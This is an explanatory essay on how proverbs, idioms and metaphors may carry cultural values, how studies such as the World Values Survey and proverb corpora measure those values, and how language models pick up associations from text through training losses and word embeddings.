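# How cultural values in language reach language models, and what multilingual training changes

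## Language, culture and values, and how a language model learns from text

An Arabic proverb translates literally as "He who does not know a falcon will roast it." A similar English proverb is "You never miss the water till the well runs dry." Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) pair the two in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, a study of the stories that AI models write from proverbs. They note that the falcon stands for prestige and social status in Arab cultures. The proverbs match only loosely, since the Arabic speaker faults someone too ignorant to see the bird's worth, while the English speaker describes regret after a loss. A listener who knew nothing of falconry would probably miss the point of the Arabic proverb.

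Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of human writing, which contain sayings like these throughout. Most of that writing is in a few languages, especially English. Researchers therefore ask whether a model picks up the values of the people who wrote its training text, whose values those are, and whether training on more languages would bring the model's answers closer to everyone else's views.

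### Figurative language

Figurative language covers expressions that speakers do not mean literally. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning can't be worked out from its words alone. For example, someone who "spills the beans" gives away a secret. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers collect 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. About 80% of the idioms, but none of the Vietnamese ones, could also be read literally, so a reader often has to judge from context which meaning is intended.

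A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as when Romeo says that Juliet is the sun. A simile makes the comparison explicit, usually with a phrase using "like" or "as", such as "as busy as a bee". *On Simile* adds that the two things must be ones people would not normally think comparable, so "my sister is like my mother" is an ordinary comparison, not a simile. A conceptual metaphor is a habit of thought rather than a single phrase. For example, English speakers treat time as money, so they talk about spending an hour, saving a minute or wasting an afternoon.

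A proverb is a short traditional saying that gives advice or a general judgement. *Jawaher*, a collection of Arabic proverbs (Magdy, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), includes a Libyan proverb that the son of a snake is a serpent, meaning that a bad father raises a bad son. Many proverbs are metaphors, like this one, but "better late than never" is literal.

Metaphors depend on shared assumptions that people need not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* entry gives the example of calling someone a gorilla, which listeners understand through traits that people habitually pretend gorillas have, whatever real gorillas are like. The literary scholar Harold Skulsky calls such assumptions "talk postulates". They belong to a community, and outsiders have to learn them. Because people can use these assumptions without believing them, a phrase can preserve an attitude that its present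 speakers no longer hold, which is a reason to be careful when inferring people's values from their idioms.

### Values, norms and conduct

The psychologist Milton Rokeach described values as "core conceptions of the desirable within every individual and society". Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) adopted this definition in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, an early study of values in language models. Cultural values are then what members of a group tend to consider important or right. Norms are more specific. They are a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do in some situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close one should stand to another person in conversation. A group that values respect for old people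 may also have a norm of giving up bus seats to them.

People can state a norm without following it, or follow a norm they privately reject because they think their neighbours expect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) entry includes cases of both. In one set of interviews from 1972 or earlier, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. The sociologist Richard LaPiere reported in 1934 that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, while the behaviour he witnessed was tolerant. Conduct can also mislead an observer. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone because their norm of sharing would have let others claim part of the catch. Someone who counted acts of sharing would have wrongly concluded that the Ik had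 no such norm.

The same separation matters for language models, although a model's "values" are only regularities in the text it produces. A researcher can ask a model whether adult children owe their parents long-term care, ask it what share of Egyptians would agree that they do, or have it draft advice for a woman whose father has fallen ill. A model may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that endorses high "power distance" (acceptance of unequal rank) in a questionnaire but writes a blunt email to a superior. Most research has used questionnaires, so most of the evidence concerns models' stated values.

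### Language, culture and country

Researchers often use the language of a question as a proxy for the asker's culture. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) explain that this is tempting because every question comes in some language, while few users mention their beliefs or their country's health system. But language is a poor guide to culture. A medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a village in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, or a patient in Buenos Aires, and these people differ in their ideas about health, their clinical norms and the resources available to them. The same problem arises with English, which has speakers in Lagos, Dublin and Singapore.

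Arabic is an even harder case because its speakers differ in language as well as in country. Magdy and colleagues gathered 10,037 proverbs in 20 varieties of Arabic and mapped them by similarity. Bahraini, Kuwaiti and Qatari proverbs overlapped heavily, while Algerian, Mauritanian and Tunisian proverbs were further apart. Almheiri and colleagues treat the Emirati, Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian dialects separately, and class Emirati as having more digital text than the other three.

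Countries do not correspond to cultures either. Indians speak Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and many other languages, so an "Indian" answer to a question about values averages over communities with different idioms and literatures. A shared language does not make a country uniform. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models with people in the United States, Mexico and Chile, lists class, region, indigeneity, generation and migration as sources of variation within each country.

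One way around the problem is to study only languages that nearly coincide with a country, as Arora and colleagues did with 13 languages, including Greek, Romanian and Vietnamese but not Spanish, Arabic or English. Even so, they had to assign Bengali to Bangladesh, although tens of millions of Indians speak it. They acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping ignores wider regions and diasporas. Still, a question in Greek is decent evidence of where the person lives, while one in English is hardly any evidence.

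### How a model learns from text

Training begins with a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it receives the English proverb up to "the well runs" and gives "dry" a probability of 0.60. The training program looks up the token that the text really contains and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to that token:

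$$\text{loss} = -\log p$$

If the model gave "dry" a probability of 0.60, the penalty is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). At 0.01, it would be about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The three older models that Arora and colleagues tested learned a variant of this task, filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage.

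The penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true, kind or typical of what people think. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a proverb in a schoolbook, a comedian's parody of the proverb or a sermon against it. The model learns how people write, and writing is an uneven sample of what people believe, because some people write far more than others and nobody writes down everything they take for granted.

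Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. During it the model comes to encode each word or passage as a representation, a list of numbers that later steps of the calculation use. Researchers compare two representations $x$ and $y$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A result near 1 means that the model encodes the two passages similarly. When Magdy and colleagues plotted representations of their Arabic proverbs, they found groups about food, mothers, children and eyes. These groups reflect the proverbs' subject matter more than their advice. For example, the proverbs that mention eyes include a Syrian one about vulnerability ("An eye cannot resist an awl") and a Kuwaiti one that expresses contempt for brazen people. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that two sayings carry the same value.

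A pretrained model continues text, and developers use post-training to make it behave like an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparison without the second model. Developers also train models to reason through problems, often on tasks where a program can check the result. Values can enter through the pretraining text and through the judgements of the people who write and rank answers in post-training. We cannot tell from a finished model's answers which of the two a value came from.

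A model is multilingual when its training text includes several languages and one set of parameters handles them all. Multilingual coverage is the number of languages in that text and their proportions. High-resource languages have plenty of digital text and low-resource languages have little. In March 2022, the German Wikipedia had about 62 times as many articles as the Tagalog one, according to Arora and colleagues. Because the languages share parameters, training in one can change the model's behaviour in another. This effect is called cross-lingual transfer. It can help a language with little text, and it could also carry over values from a language with more.

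### The World Values Survey

Researchers need a measurement of a population's values to judge whether a model's values match them. Many use the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981 and which has since run in more than 120 countries and societies, in waves about five years apart. For the seventh wave, dated 2017 to 2022, national teams interviewed adults in private households, mostly face to face and whatever their citizenship or language. The rules required an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. That wave closed in April 2024, when Indian data from 2023 were added, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and in a notice a year later the World Values Survey (2025)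 said it aimed to cover more than 80 countries. Researchers who use the seventh wave are therefore comparing current models with answers that people mostly gave before chat assistants existed.

The World Values Survey uses short, closed questions. Respondents first rate how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in their lives, on a four-point scale. The interviewer then shows them a card listing eleven qualities that children might learn at home, including independence, imagination, religious faith and obedience, and they choose up to five. In another item, they agree or disagree with the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents." In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) tests models with later questions from the survey, about whether freedom matters more than security, whether the respondent believes in hell and whether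 abortion is ever justifiable.

A survey item needs some conversion before a model can answer it. Arora and colleagues turned a question about time for home life into a sentence with a blank, "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and compared the probabilities of two ways to fill it:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{important}) - \log P(\text{unimportant})$$

A positive score means that the model favours "important". Researchers usually just ask a chat model the question, but its answer may depend on the wording. The survey's interviewers must read every question exactly as written and in the same order, so that answers stay comparable. In 2022, Johnson asked Google's LaMDA near-equivalent versions of a question about family, and changes as small as "important" to "unimportant" produced divergent answers, so a single answer to one wording is poor evidence of anything stable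 in a model.

Value alignment with a population is how closely a model's answers match those of the people surveyed. People within any population disagree, so a careful comparison includes the spread of answers as well as the average. A model's default values are the ones it expresses when nobody has specified a country, culture or persona.

The survey has limits as a measure. It records what people tell an interviewer, and the landlords and LaPiere's Americans show that what people say only partly predicts what they do. It also reports results by country. Its rules require a translation into each language spoken by at least 15% of a country's people. In India, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada each have tens of millions of speakers but fall below that threshold. A national team may add such languages but does not have to.

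### Four claims

The argument that runs from proverbs to multilingual training has four steps:

1. Figurative speech carries some of its speakers' values.
2. Language models absorb values from the text they learn from.
3. Because a few languages dominate that text, the values that models express tilt towards the people who write in them.
4. Training on more languages corrects the tilt.

Each of these three claims could be true or false separately, though people often present them as one story. Proverbs might carry values that a model never absorbs, if it learns them only as strings of words. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, because models might absorb values chiefly from plain statements in news reports, laws and arguments. The third could be false even if models absorb many values in pretraining, since post-training might override them. *Understanding Cultural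 Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares American and Chinese models and finds that they reflect the values of the country that developed them. Either pretraining or post-training could produce this pattern.

The fourth claim is the easiest to believe for the wrong reason, because "better at a language" can mean several things. A model may write fluent Tamil but know little about Tamil weddings. It may also know a great deal about them and still give the marriage advice a Californian would. Performance in a language, knowledge of a culture and agreement with its people's values therefore need separate tests. *CultureScope* (2025) supports separating the first two. In its experiments on Spanish and Chinese cultures, cultural capability depended on what a model knew about the culture, and knowing the language was not enough.

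## What proverbs, idioms and metaphors reveal about their speakers' values

Scholars studied whether figurative speech carries its speakers' values long before there were language models. Linguists have compared the metaphors that different languages use for one subject, such as anger or happiness. Psychologists and folklorists have collected proverbs and studied what conduct they recommend. Proverbs are usually more direct evidence of values, because most metaphors and idioms describe without recommending anything. For example, someone who says that a friend is "on cloud nine" is only reporting that the friend is happy.

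### Conceptual metaphors

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out the theory of conceptual metaphors, such as time as money, in 1980. Kövecses (2010), in *Metaphor and Culture*, describes each metaphor as a set of correspondences, which linguists call a mapping, between two domains. The target domain is the subject people want to talk about, and the source domain is the more familiar one they take their words from.

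For example, angry English speakers "boil with rage", "let off steam" or "blow their top". All three phrases treat anger as a hot fluid in a closed container:

| Source domain: hot fluid in a container | Target domain: anger |
|---|---|
| The container | The angry person's body |
| The fluid | The anger |
| Heat and pressure | How strong the anger is |
| The explosion | Loss of control |

The mapping explains why people understand phrases they have never heard before, such as "the lid was starting to rattle" as a description of a furious manager. It also explains why the idiom "blow your top" means to lose one's temper.

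### Which metaphors recur, and why they vary

Some conceptual metaphors turn up in unrelated languages. Speakers of English, Mandarin, Hindi and Sesotho all talk about time as if it were space. English, Chinese and Hungarian all describe happiness as "up". The Chinese word *gao-xing* combines "high" and "spirit", and a Hungarian speaker who enjoyed a film can say that it threw them upwards. These three languages belong to different families and have had little influence on one another, so borrowing is an unlikely explanation.

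Kövecses follows Lakoff and Johnson in tracing metaphors for emotions such as happiness and anger to the body. Happy people everywhere tend to move about, jump and smile. Anger raises skin temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, and English, Hungarian, Polish, Chinese, Japanese, Wolof and Zulu all have some version of a metaphor that describes an angry person as a container under pressure. Seven languages out of several thousand are weak evidence for a universal, but in *Universality in Metaphorical Conceptualization*, Kövecses (2005) claims only that these metaphors could be universal and does not expect to find them in every language.

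Kövecses argues that metaphors for anger differ between cultures, even though people have the same kind of body, because the body reacts to anger in several ways at once and cultures attend to different reactions. English and Hungarian speakers give heat and pressure about equal attention. Chinese speakers concentrate on pressure, while the Ilongot of the Philippines speak of a general state of arousal. The emphasis can also shift within a language. The linguist Caroline Gevaert found that English writers between 850 and 950 described anger mainly as heat, that later writers described it mostly as pressure, and that from the fourteenth century they combined the two. Since English speakers' bodies did not change in that time, the shift reflects a change in either the culture or the kinds of text that survive.

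Cultures also differ in the details of this picture. In Chinese, excess *qi*, the energy that Chinese medicine and philosophy describe as flowing through the body, builds up inside the angry person. It acts as a gas, so it presses outwards but, unlike the fluid in English metaphors, isn't hot. Japanese speakers have the English metaphors for anger and also many expressions that place it in the *hara*, or belly. Zulu speakers place anger in the heart, which English speakers mostly associate with love. In the Zulu metaphor, daily events fill the heart with other emotions until it can hold no more, and the person loses control. Kövecses (2005) concludes in *Cross-Cultural Variation* that the general picture may be near-universal but that these detailed versions are not.

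Metaphors for anger are good evidence about culture but much weaker evidence about values. Chinese speakers' description of anger as excess *qi* reflects ideas from Chinese medicine, but it doesn't show whether they think it shameful to shout at a colleague. The shared image of anger as a container that can explode may imply a mild norm that people should control their anger, since explosions are dangerous. But if speakers of all seven languages share that norm, it isn't evidence of how their values differ.

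A few metaphors do express a judgement. Kövecses points out that men in English-speaking countries call women "chick", "kitten", "cookie" or "dish", comparing them to small animals and sweet food, and that women rarely talk about men in these terms. When women do compare men to furry animals, they choose large ones, such as bears. The attitude is clear, but it belongs to some men rather than to all English speakers.

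Most metaphors are more open to speculative interpretation. Chinese speakers can describe happiness as flowers in the heart, while English speakers describe it as being off the ground. The linguist Ning Yu reads this contrast as a sign that the Chinese are more introverted and Americans more extroverted. This reasoning is circular, because it uses the metaphors as evidence for the difference in character that is supposed to explain them. Testing his interpretation would require a separate measure of introversion. Elizabeth Riddle argues that speakers of Hmong, a language of Laos and Thailand, think of life as a string that can break. Her argument is more persuasive because she supports it with their social behaviour as well as their vocabulary.

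Circumstances can also change people's metaphors while their values stay the same. Frank Boers studied ten years of writing about the economy and found that writers described it in terms of health and illness more often in winter than in summer. A Hungarian electrical engineer wrote to a newspaper that his country had belonged to Europe's "electric circuit" since Saint Stephen. English speakers "spend" time and Hungarians "fill" it, but these phrases alone do not show that Hungarians are less businesslike about their hours.

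### Risk in Chinese, American and German proverbs

In the 1990s three psychologists compared proverbs with a separate measure of how people behave. Two of them, Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee, had already found that Chinese students took more financial risk than American students. In two of their questions, described in Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes*, students chose between a certain $400 and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing, and between an investment with a fixed 4% return and one returning between 0 and 8%. The Chinese students were more inclined to gamble in both cases. Students from both countries had predicted the opposite, according to Weber and Hsee's *Models and mosaics* (1999).

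Weber and Hsee explained the result with their "cushion hypothesis". In a collectivist society, people who lose money can expect help from family and friends, so a financial gamble is less dangerous for them. Such help can't cure an illness or raise a grade, and the Chinese students were bolder only about investments, not about medical or academic decisions. When the researchers controlled for how many people each student said they could turn to for money, nationality no longer significantly predicted risk-taking.

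China's economic situation in the 1990s might still have produced the difference. In *What Folklore Tells Us about Risk and Risk Taking*, Weber, Hsee and Sokolowska (1998) studied proverbs to find out whether the difference was older. They reasoned that proverbs accumulate over centuries, so a difference caused only by recent conditions should not appear in them.

In one of two studies in Ohio State University's *A Bird in The Hand?* (1998), 82 American and 87 Chinese students rated 34 proverbs about risk, 17 from each country. The American proverbs included "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush", and the Chinese ones included "Failure is the mother of success". The students read all the proverbs in their own language, and the researchers did not tell them which country each came from. They rated each proverb's advice for a financial situation and for a social one, on a scale from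 1 (avoid risk) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (seek risk). Both nationalities rated the Chinese proverbs as more favourable to risk overall. In one group of proverbs, the American students gave the American proverbs an average of 2.83 and the Chinese proverbs 3.07.

The difference is small, at 0.24 points on a scale that spans four, and both averages are close to neutral, so it would be wrong to say that Chinese proverbs urge people to take risks. It also depends heavily on which proverbs the researchers chose. Replacing one proverb rated 2 with one rated 4 in a set of 17 moves the average by 2/17, or about 0.12. Two such replacements would close the gap, and anyone compiling an American list could pick "Fortune favors the bold" as easily as "Look before you leap". The students also weren't completely blind to origin, since most Americans would recognise "A bird in the hand". The best reason to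 take the result seriously is that Chinese and American raters agreed on its direction.

The two sets of proverbs differed more in the kinds of decisions they seemed to apply to. The American students judged 95% of the American proverbs applicable to financial decisions but only 63% applicable to social ones. For the Chinese proverbs, the figures were 78% and 73%. Weber and Hsee take this as a sign that social concerns matter about as much as material ones in a collectivist society. Because the gap between financial and social decisions was much wider for the American proverbs, this finding looks more reliable than the one about risk, although it also depends on the choice of proverbs.

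The paper's other study added Germany, whose economy resembles that of the United States but which the researchers considered closer to China in its social safety net and collectivism. Raters placed the German proverbs between the American and Chinese ones, but nearer to the Chinese. This fits the idea that proverbs reflect collectivism rather than present-day wealth. However, Germany is only one extra country, and both it and China differ from the United States in many other ways.

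Chinese students also saw more encouragement to take risks than American students did in the same proverbs, but only when they applied the proverbs to money. When the students applied them to social situations, where a mistake might alienate people they relied on, the difference disappeared. So the advice people take from a proverb depends partly on the values they bring to it, as well as on its words.

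There is a further reason not to infer that Chinese people like risk. Weber and Hsee use a model in which the price that someone will pay for a risky option $X$ depends on its expected return $V(X)$ and on how risky it seems to that person, $R(X)$. In its simplest form:

$$\text{price}(X) = V(X) + b\,R(X)$$

The number $b$ represents a person's attitude to the risk they perceive, and it is negative if they dislike that risk. Two people can therefore offer different prices because they perceive different amounts of risk or because their attitudes to it differ. Weber and Hsee estimated both parts and found that Chinese respondents rated the same investments as less risky than Americans did, but $b$ did not differ significantly between the two groups. Anyone who had taken the Chinese proverbs as evidence of a taste for danger would have mistaken a difference in circumstances for a difference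 in values.

In *Cross-cultural differences in risk taking*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2009) doubts that the proverbs influenced anybody's choices. He suggests that if the size of people's support networks explains the whole difference in risk taking, people may simply repeat the proverbs that suit what they would do anyway. On this account, the Chinese have denser networks, take more risks and pass on sayings that make this sound wise. Mercier thinks proverbs could still matter when people have to defend a decision. In an experiment by Donnel Briley and colleagues, participants from the United States and Hong Kong made similar choices unless they had to give reasons, in which case they chose more in line with their own culture's values. A proverb is a ready-made justification, so it might tip a close decision, though the experiment didn't test proverbs.

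### What nearly 50,000 proverbs recommend

A much larger collection reduces the problem of hand-picked examples. For *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) collected 49,528 proverbs from seven published dictionaries, after removing duplicates. They had Google's language model Gemma 3 rate each proverb, presented with a short explanation of its gist, on ten questions such as "Does the proverb favor risk or caution?" Most of the scales ran from strong support for one side, through indifference, to strong support for the other.

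Two research assistants rated a random sample of 500 proverbs on the same questions as the model. On every question, the model's ratings correlated more closely with the assistants' average than the two assistants' ratings did with each other. This comparison favors the model, because averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual error. The researchers also compared the average rating on each of nine value dimensions. The correlation was 0.74 between the model and the humans, and 0.84 between the two humans. The method is accurate enough to show the broad pattern but not fine distinctions.

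The model classed 67.1% of the proverbs as prescriptive, meaning that they give guidance on how to act, and the assistants classed 73.8% that way. "Measure twice, cut once" is prescriptive, while "Every rose has its thorn" just describes the world. Proverbs about preparation, prudence and moderation were the most prescriptive, and those about fate, death and suffering the least, presumably because there is little point in giving advice about things people can't change. Dictionary editors' definitions of a proverb may explain part of the high overall share, but probably not most of it. One of the seven books, *A Dictionary of Proverbs*, defines a proverb as a saying that offers advice or presents a moral, but the share differed little between the seven books, including those with other definitions.

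The model's results matched the assistants' on four tendencies in the prescriptive proverbs, which favoured caution over risk, long-term over short-term results, honesty over deception and kindness over malice. The proverbs also leaned moderately towards suspicion over trust, as in "Trust, but verify". Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that misplaced trust can do a person serious harm at once, while the benefits of trusting people are often small and gradual.

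The researchers measured disagreement among proverbs with a score they call polarity, which is 0 when every proverb that takes a side takes the same one and 1 when they split evenly. Honesty and kindness scored low. Autonomy against compliance scored about 0.65 in both sets of ratings, so English has many proverbs in favor of each. Cooperation against competition, equality against hierarchy, and self-interest against the interests of others also averaged close to neutral, because opposing proverbs largely cancelled out.

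The model and the human raters disagreed most on these contested subjects. The human raters thought the proverbs leaned towards hierarchy and self-interest. The model rated them as neutral or slightly in favour of other people's interests, and as leaning towards autonomy, which the human raters did not. With only two human raters, it is hard to say which ratings were right. The scales may have had some influence, because the published wording of the equality question includes "strongly favoring equality" but no matching option for hierarchy.

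It is also unclear whose values these are. Five of the seven collections concentrate on American or British proverbs. The other two cover the world, and one of them, *The Multicultural Dictionary of Proverbs*, is advertised as containing more than 20,000 adages from over 120 languages, nationalities and ethnic groups, so a large part of this "English-language" collection may be translated. The main patterns were similar in all seven books. This could mean that people everywhere value prudence and honesty, or that editors choose proverbs that English-language readers will find wise. Lejarraga and colleagues acknowledge that collections do not correspond neatly to cultures and that testing for cross-cultural agreement will require proverbs in other languages.

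### The proverbs that people know

Dictionaries list proverbs in common use alongside ones that nobody has used for a century. To separate them, the Russian folklorist Grigorij Permjakov proposed the paremiological minimum, a list of the proverbs that practically all native speakers know. Researchers have since compiled such lists by several methods. For the American list, students from four regions wrote down every proverb they could think of in twenty minutes, then said how familiar they were with 315 others.

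For a master's thesis at Durham University, *All for one and one for all*, Morrow (2025) used lists of proverbs for Slovenia, the Czech Republic, the United States, Spain, Somalia and Korea. Morrow picked out proverbs that seemed to encourage or discourage behaviour in groups, and three raters sorted them into nine categories. "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", for example, counts as conformity. Proverbs about honesty, deterring cheats, conformity, reputation and returning like for like were relatively common in all six countries.

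Morrow found no significant difference between the countries for any of the nine categories and takes this as evidence of consistency, but the thesis's statistics do not show whether the six countries differ. For the deterrence of cheats, Morrow reports a chi-square value of 24 with 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.242. A chi-square of 24 with 5 degrees of freedom actually gives a p-value of about 0.0002, a highly significant difference. The reported p-value fits 20 degrees of freedom, which is what the calculation gives if each country enters as a single data point and two of them have the same score. Such a test, with only six data points, would find no significant difference for almost any set of proverbs.

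The thesis is more useful for its candid account of how difficult proverbs are to compare. Morrow chose which proverbs to include, and speaks only English fluently. A popular Korean proverb that translates as "To eat the chicken and hold out a duck's drumstick" is an equivalent of "Honesty is the best policy", but someone working only from the English translation might have classified it as a proverb about hospitality. The two other raters struggled with sayings like this until Morrow shared explanations from other sources.

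Du, Liu and Yu (2024), in *中西谚语多元价值观资源库建设及对比研究*, took a broader approach and built a database of Chinese and Western proverbs. Their scheme covers motives and needs, shared and distinctive values, the judgement a proverb expresses and the settings in which people use it. They found the two traditions similar in judgements, settings and some values, but different in the specific content they express. This resembles Kövecses's account of anger, in which cultures share the general idea but differ in the details. But "Western" covers many countries, so the comparison may hide differences among them as large as those between China and any one of them.

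### From a saying to a value

Knowing what a proverb recommends does not show that its speakers agree with it. The oldest objection to inferring values from proverbs is that they contradict one another. The English writer Nicholas Breton published a book of opposing proverbs in 1631, and English speakers still say both "Many hands make light work" and "Too many cooks spoil the broth". A critic could argue that if a language has a proverb for every occasion, its proverbs reveal nothing about what its speakers value.

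Lejarraga and colleagues' results only partly answer this. Proverbs are not evenly split on every subject, and few English ones praise cruelty. But proverbs almost anywhere would probably show near-unanimous support for honesty and kindness, so that support reveals little about how cultures differ. The World Values Survey includes a question about whether children should learn independence or obedience because societies disagree about it, and this is close to the subject on which English proverbs are most divided. Proverbs are therefore least informative on the subjects where comparing values would be most interesting. Lejarraga and colleagues think that people keep opposing proverbs because the best course of action depends on the situation. If so, inferring a culture's values from its proverbs would require knowing which ones people use, and when.

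Proverbs may also be too old to reflect their speakers' values. Many come from societies that their present speakers would hardly recognise, and plenty of parents who know "Spare the rod and spoil the child" would never hit a child. But advice can still be useful when its imagery is old, as "Don't put the cart before the horse" is to people who have never owned either. A saying also survives only if each generation repeats it, which suggests that people kept finding a use for it. As Lejarraga and colleagues admit, this makes proverbs better evidence of durable views than of recent ones. A society whose views on the role of women had changed since 1970 might still have much the same proverbs.

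Many proverbs also belong to no single culture. A Sumerian text warns that people will not believe a liar who later tells the truth, and one of the best-known Somali proverbs makes nearly the same point. The Finnish folklorist Matti Kuusi built a database of about 8,300 proverbs, some of which occur across most of the world. Other proverbs spread with the Bible. This overlap weakens claims about differences between cultures more than claims about values in general. People may borrow a saying because they agree with it, but a saying shared by Spanish and Slovene speakers can't show how their values differ.

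Collectors' choices are perhaps the most serious difficulty, because readers can't see what was left out. The *Dictionary of Authentic American Proverbs* includes only sayings coined in North America, which excludes many that Americans use daily. The *Little Oxford Dictionary of Proverbs* draws on the Bible, the classics and popular culture. A reader who used each book to judge a nation's values would reach different conclusions. Weber and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, since they used 17 proverbs to represent all of China.

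A defender of the inference can reply that the evidence lies in how and how often people use a proverb, not in whether it exists. Measuring use would settle many of the contradictions. If parents quoted proverbs about obedience to their children ten times as often as proverbs about independence, that would be some evidence of what they value, even though both kinds appear in the dictionary. Measuring use would also exclude proverbs that nobody quotes and reduce the influence of collectors. Lejarraga and colleagues count each proverb once, however common it is, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

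A proverb can become more common in print without any change in people's values. Morrow found in Google's counts of phrases in books that "All for one and one for all" overtook "Blood is thicker than water" during the Second World War, perhaps because writers were encouraging strangers to treat one another as family. But it had also done so in the mid-1840s, around the time that Alexandre Dumas published *The Three Musketeers*, in which it is a famous line, so the novel's popularity may explain the earlier rise.

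People also quote proverbs for purposes of their own. Abraham Lincoln used the warning not to swap horses in the middle of the stream as a general argument for caution and to support his own re-election. In 1918 the journal of a British military hospital printed "Hun-esty is the worst policy", a joke about the Germans that relied on readers knowing "Honesty is the best policy". A simple search for near-matches might count it as a use of the original proverb. To learn what people value from such examples, a researcher would have to read them in context and note who was speaking, to whom and whether they meant it. Written text offers relatively few cases to study because, as Lejarraga and colleagues point out, proverbs are more common in speech.

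## How associations in text become associations in a model

A language model can pick up a community's associations from ordinary prose as well as from proverbs. Suppose novels and news reports often mention bankers within a few words of expensive cars and private schools. A program that learns to predict words will come to associate "banker" with "rich", even if nobody ever wrote that bankers are rich. Researchers understand this process best in programs much simpler than chat assistants.

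### Learning from the company words keep

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs such as word2vec choose these vectors so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that are close together. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, describe this process for occupations. Each context that "banker" shares with "affluent" or "moneyed" moves its vector towards theirs, while "nanny" moves towards "needy" and "destitute". If "doctor" and "lawyer" both occur near "office", their vectors will be close even if no sentence contains both.

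The quantity behind this is how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For words $i$ and $j$, it is called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability that a short passage contains word $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the probability that it contains both words. In a million passages where 1,000 contain "banker" and 5,000 contain "rich", about five would contain both if the words were unrelated. If 40 do, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is about 2.1.

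Word2vec in effect searches for vectors whose products approximate these scores. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but at 300 numbers per word the vectors contain only three million numbers, too few to record each score separately. The vectors therefore have to capture patterns that many pairs share, and these patterns also produce scores for pairs that rarely or never occur in the training text.

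In the best-known pattern in word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The pattern survives even when researchers remove every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart from the training text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a mathematical model in which each word has attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The words near "queen" therefore reflect that it is both royal and feminine, even when "king" is not among them.

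Large language models predict words from much longer contexts than word2vec does, but Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found at least one strong similarity. Words close together in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. From this they derived that the main directions in an embedding should first separate plants from animals and then make finer distinctions, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in both word2vec and the word vectors that Google's language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its output. Their evidence concerns categories of things, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't directly show that values are learned the same way.

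An association is also weaker than a value, because a text can link two words without endorsing the link. Kozlowski and colleagues found that "criminal" lies nearer to "poor" than to "rich", but an essay attacking that stereotype would use the words together just as an essay endorsing it would. Language models can use negation and context, which word2vec mostly can't, but their associations can still differ from their stated views. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models designed to be unbiased still showed social biases on tests adapted from psychology.

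### How a contrast becomes a direction

To find where a word falls between two opposites, such as individual and collective, researchers subtract one opposite's vector from the other's and measure how far along the resulting direction the word lies. The following two-dimensional vectors are invented, since real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

Let "individual" be $(1,1)$ and "collective" be $(4,5)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a direction of length 1:

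$$\hat u=\frac{(3,4)}{5}=(0.6,\,0.8)$$

A word's projection is the product of its vector with this direction. For "family", at $(3,4)$, it is $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5.0$.

| Word | Invented vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| individual | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| career | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| family | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| collective | (4, 5) | 6.4 |

In this invented example, "family" is closer to the collective end than "career" is.

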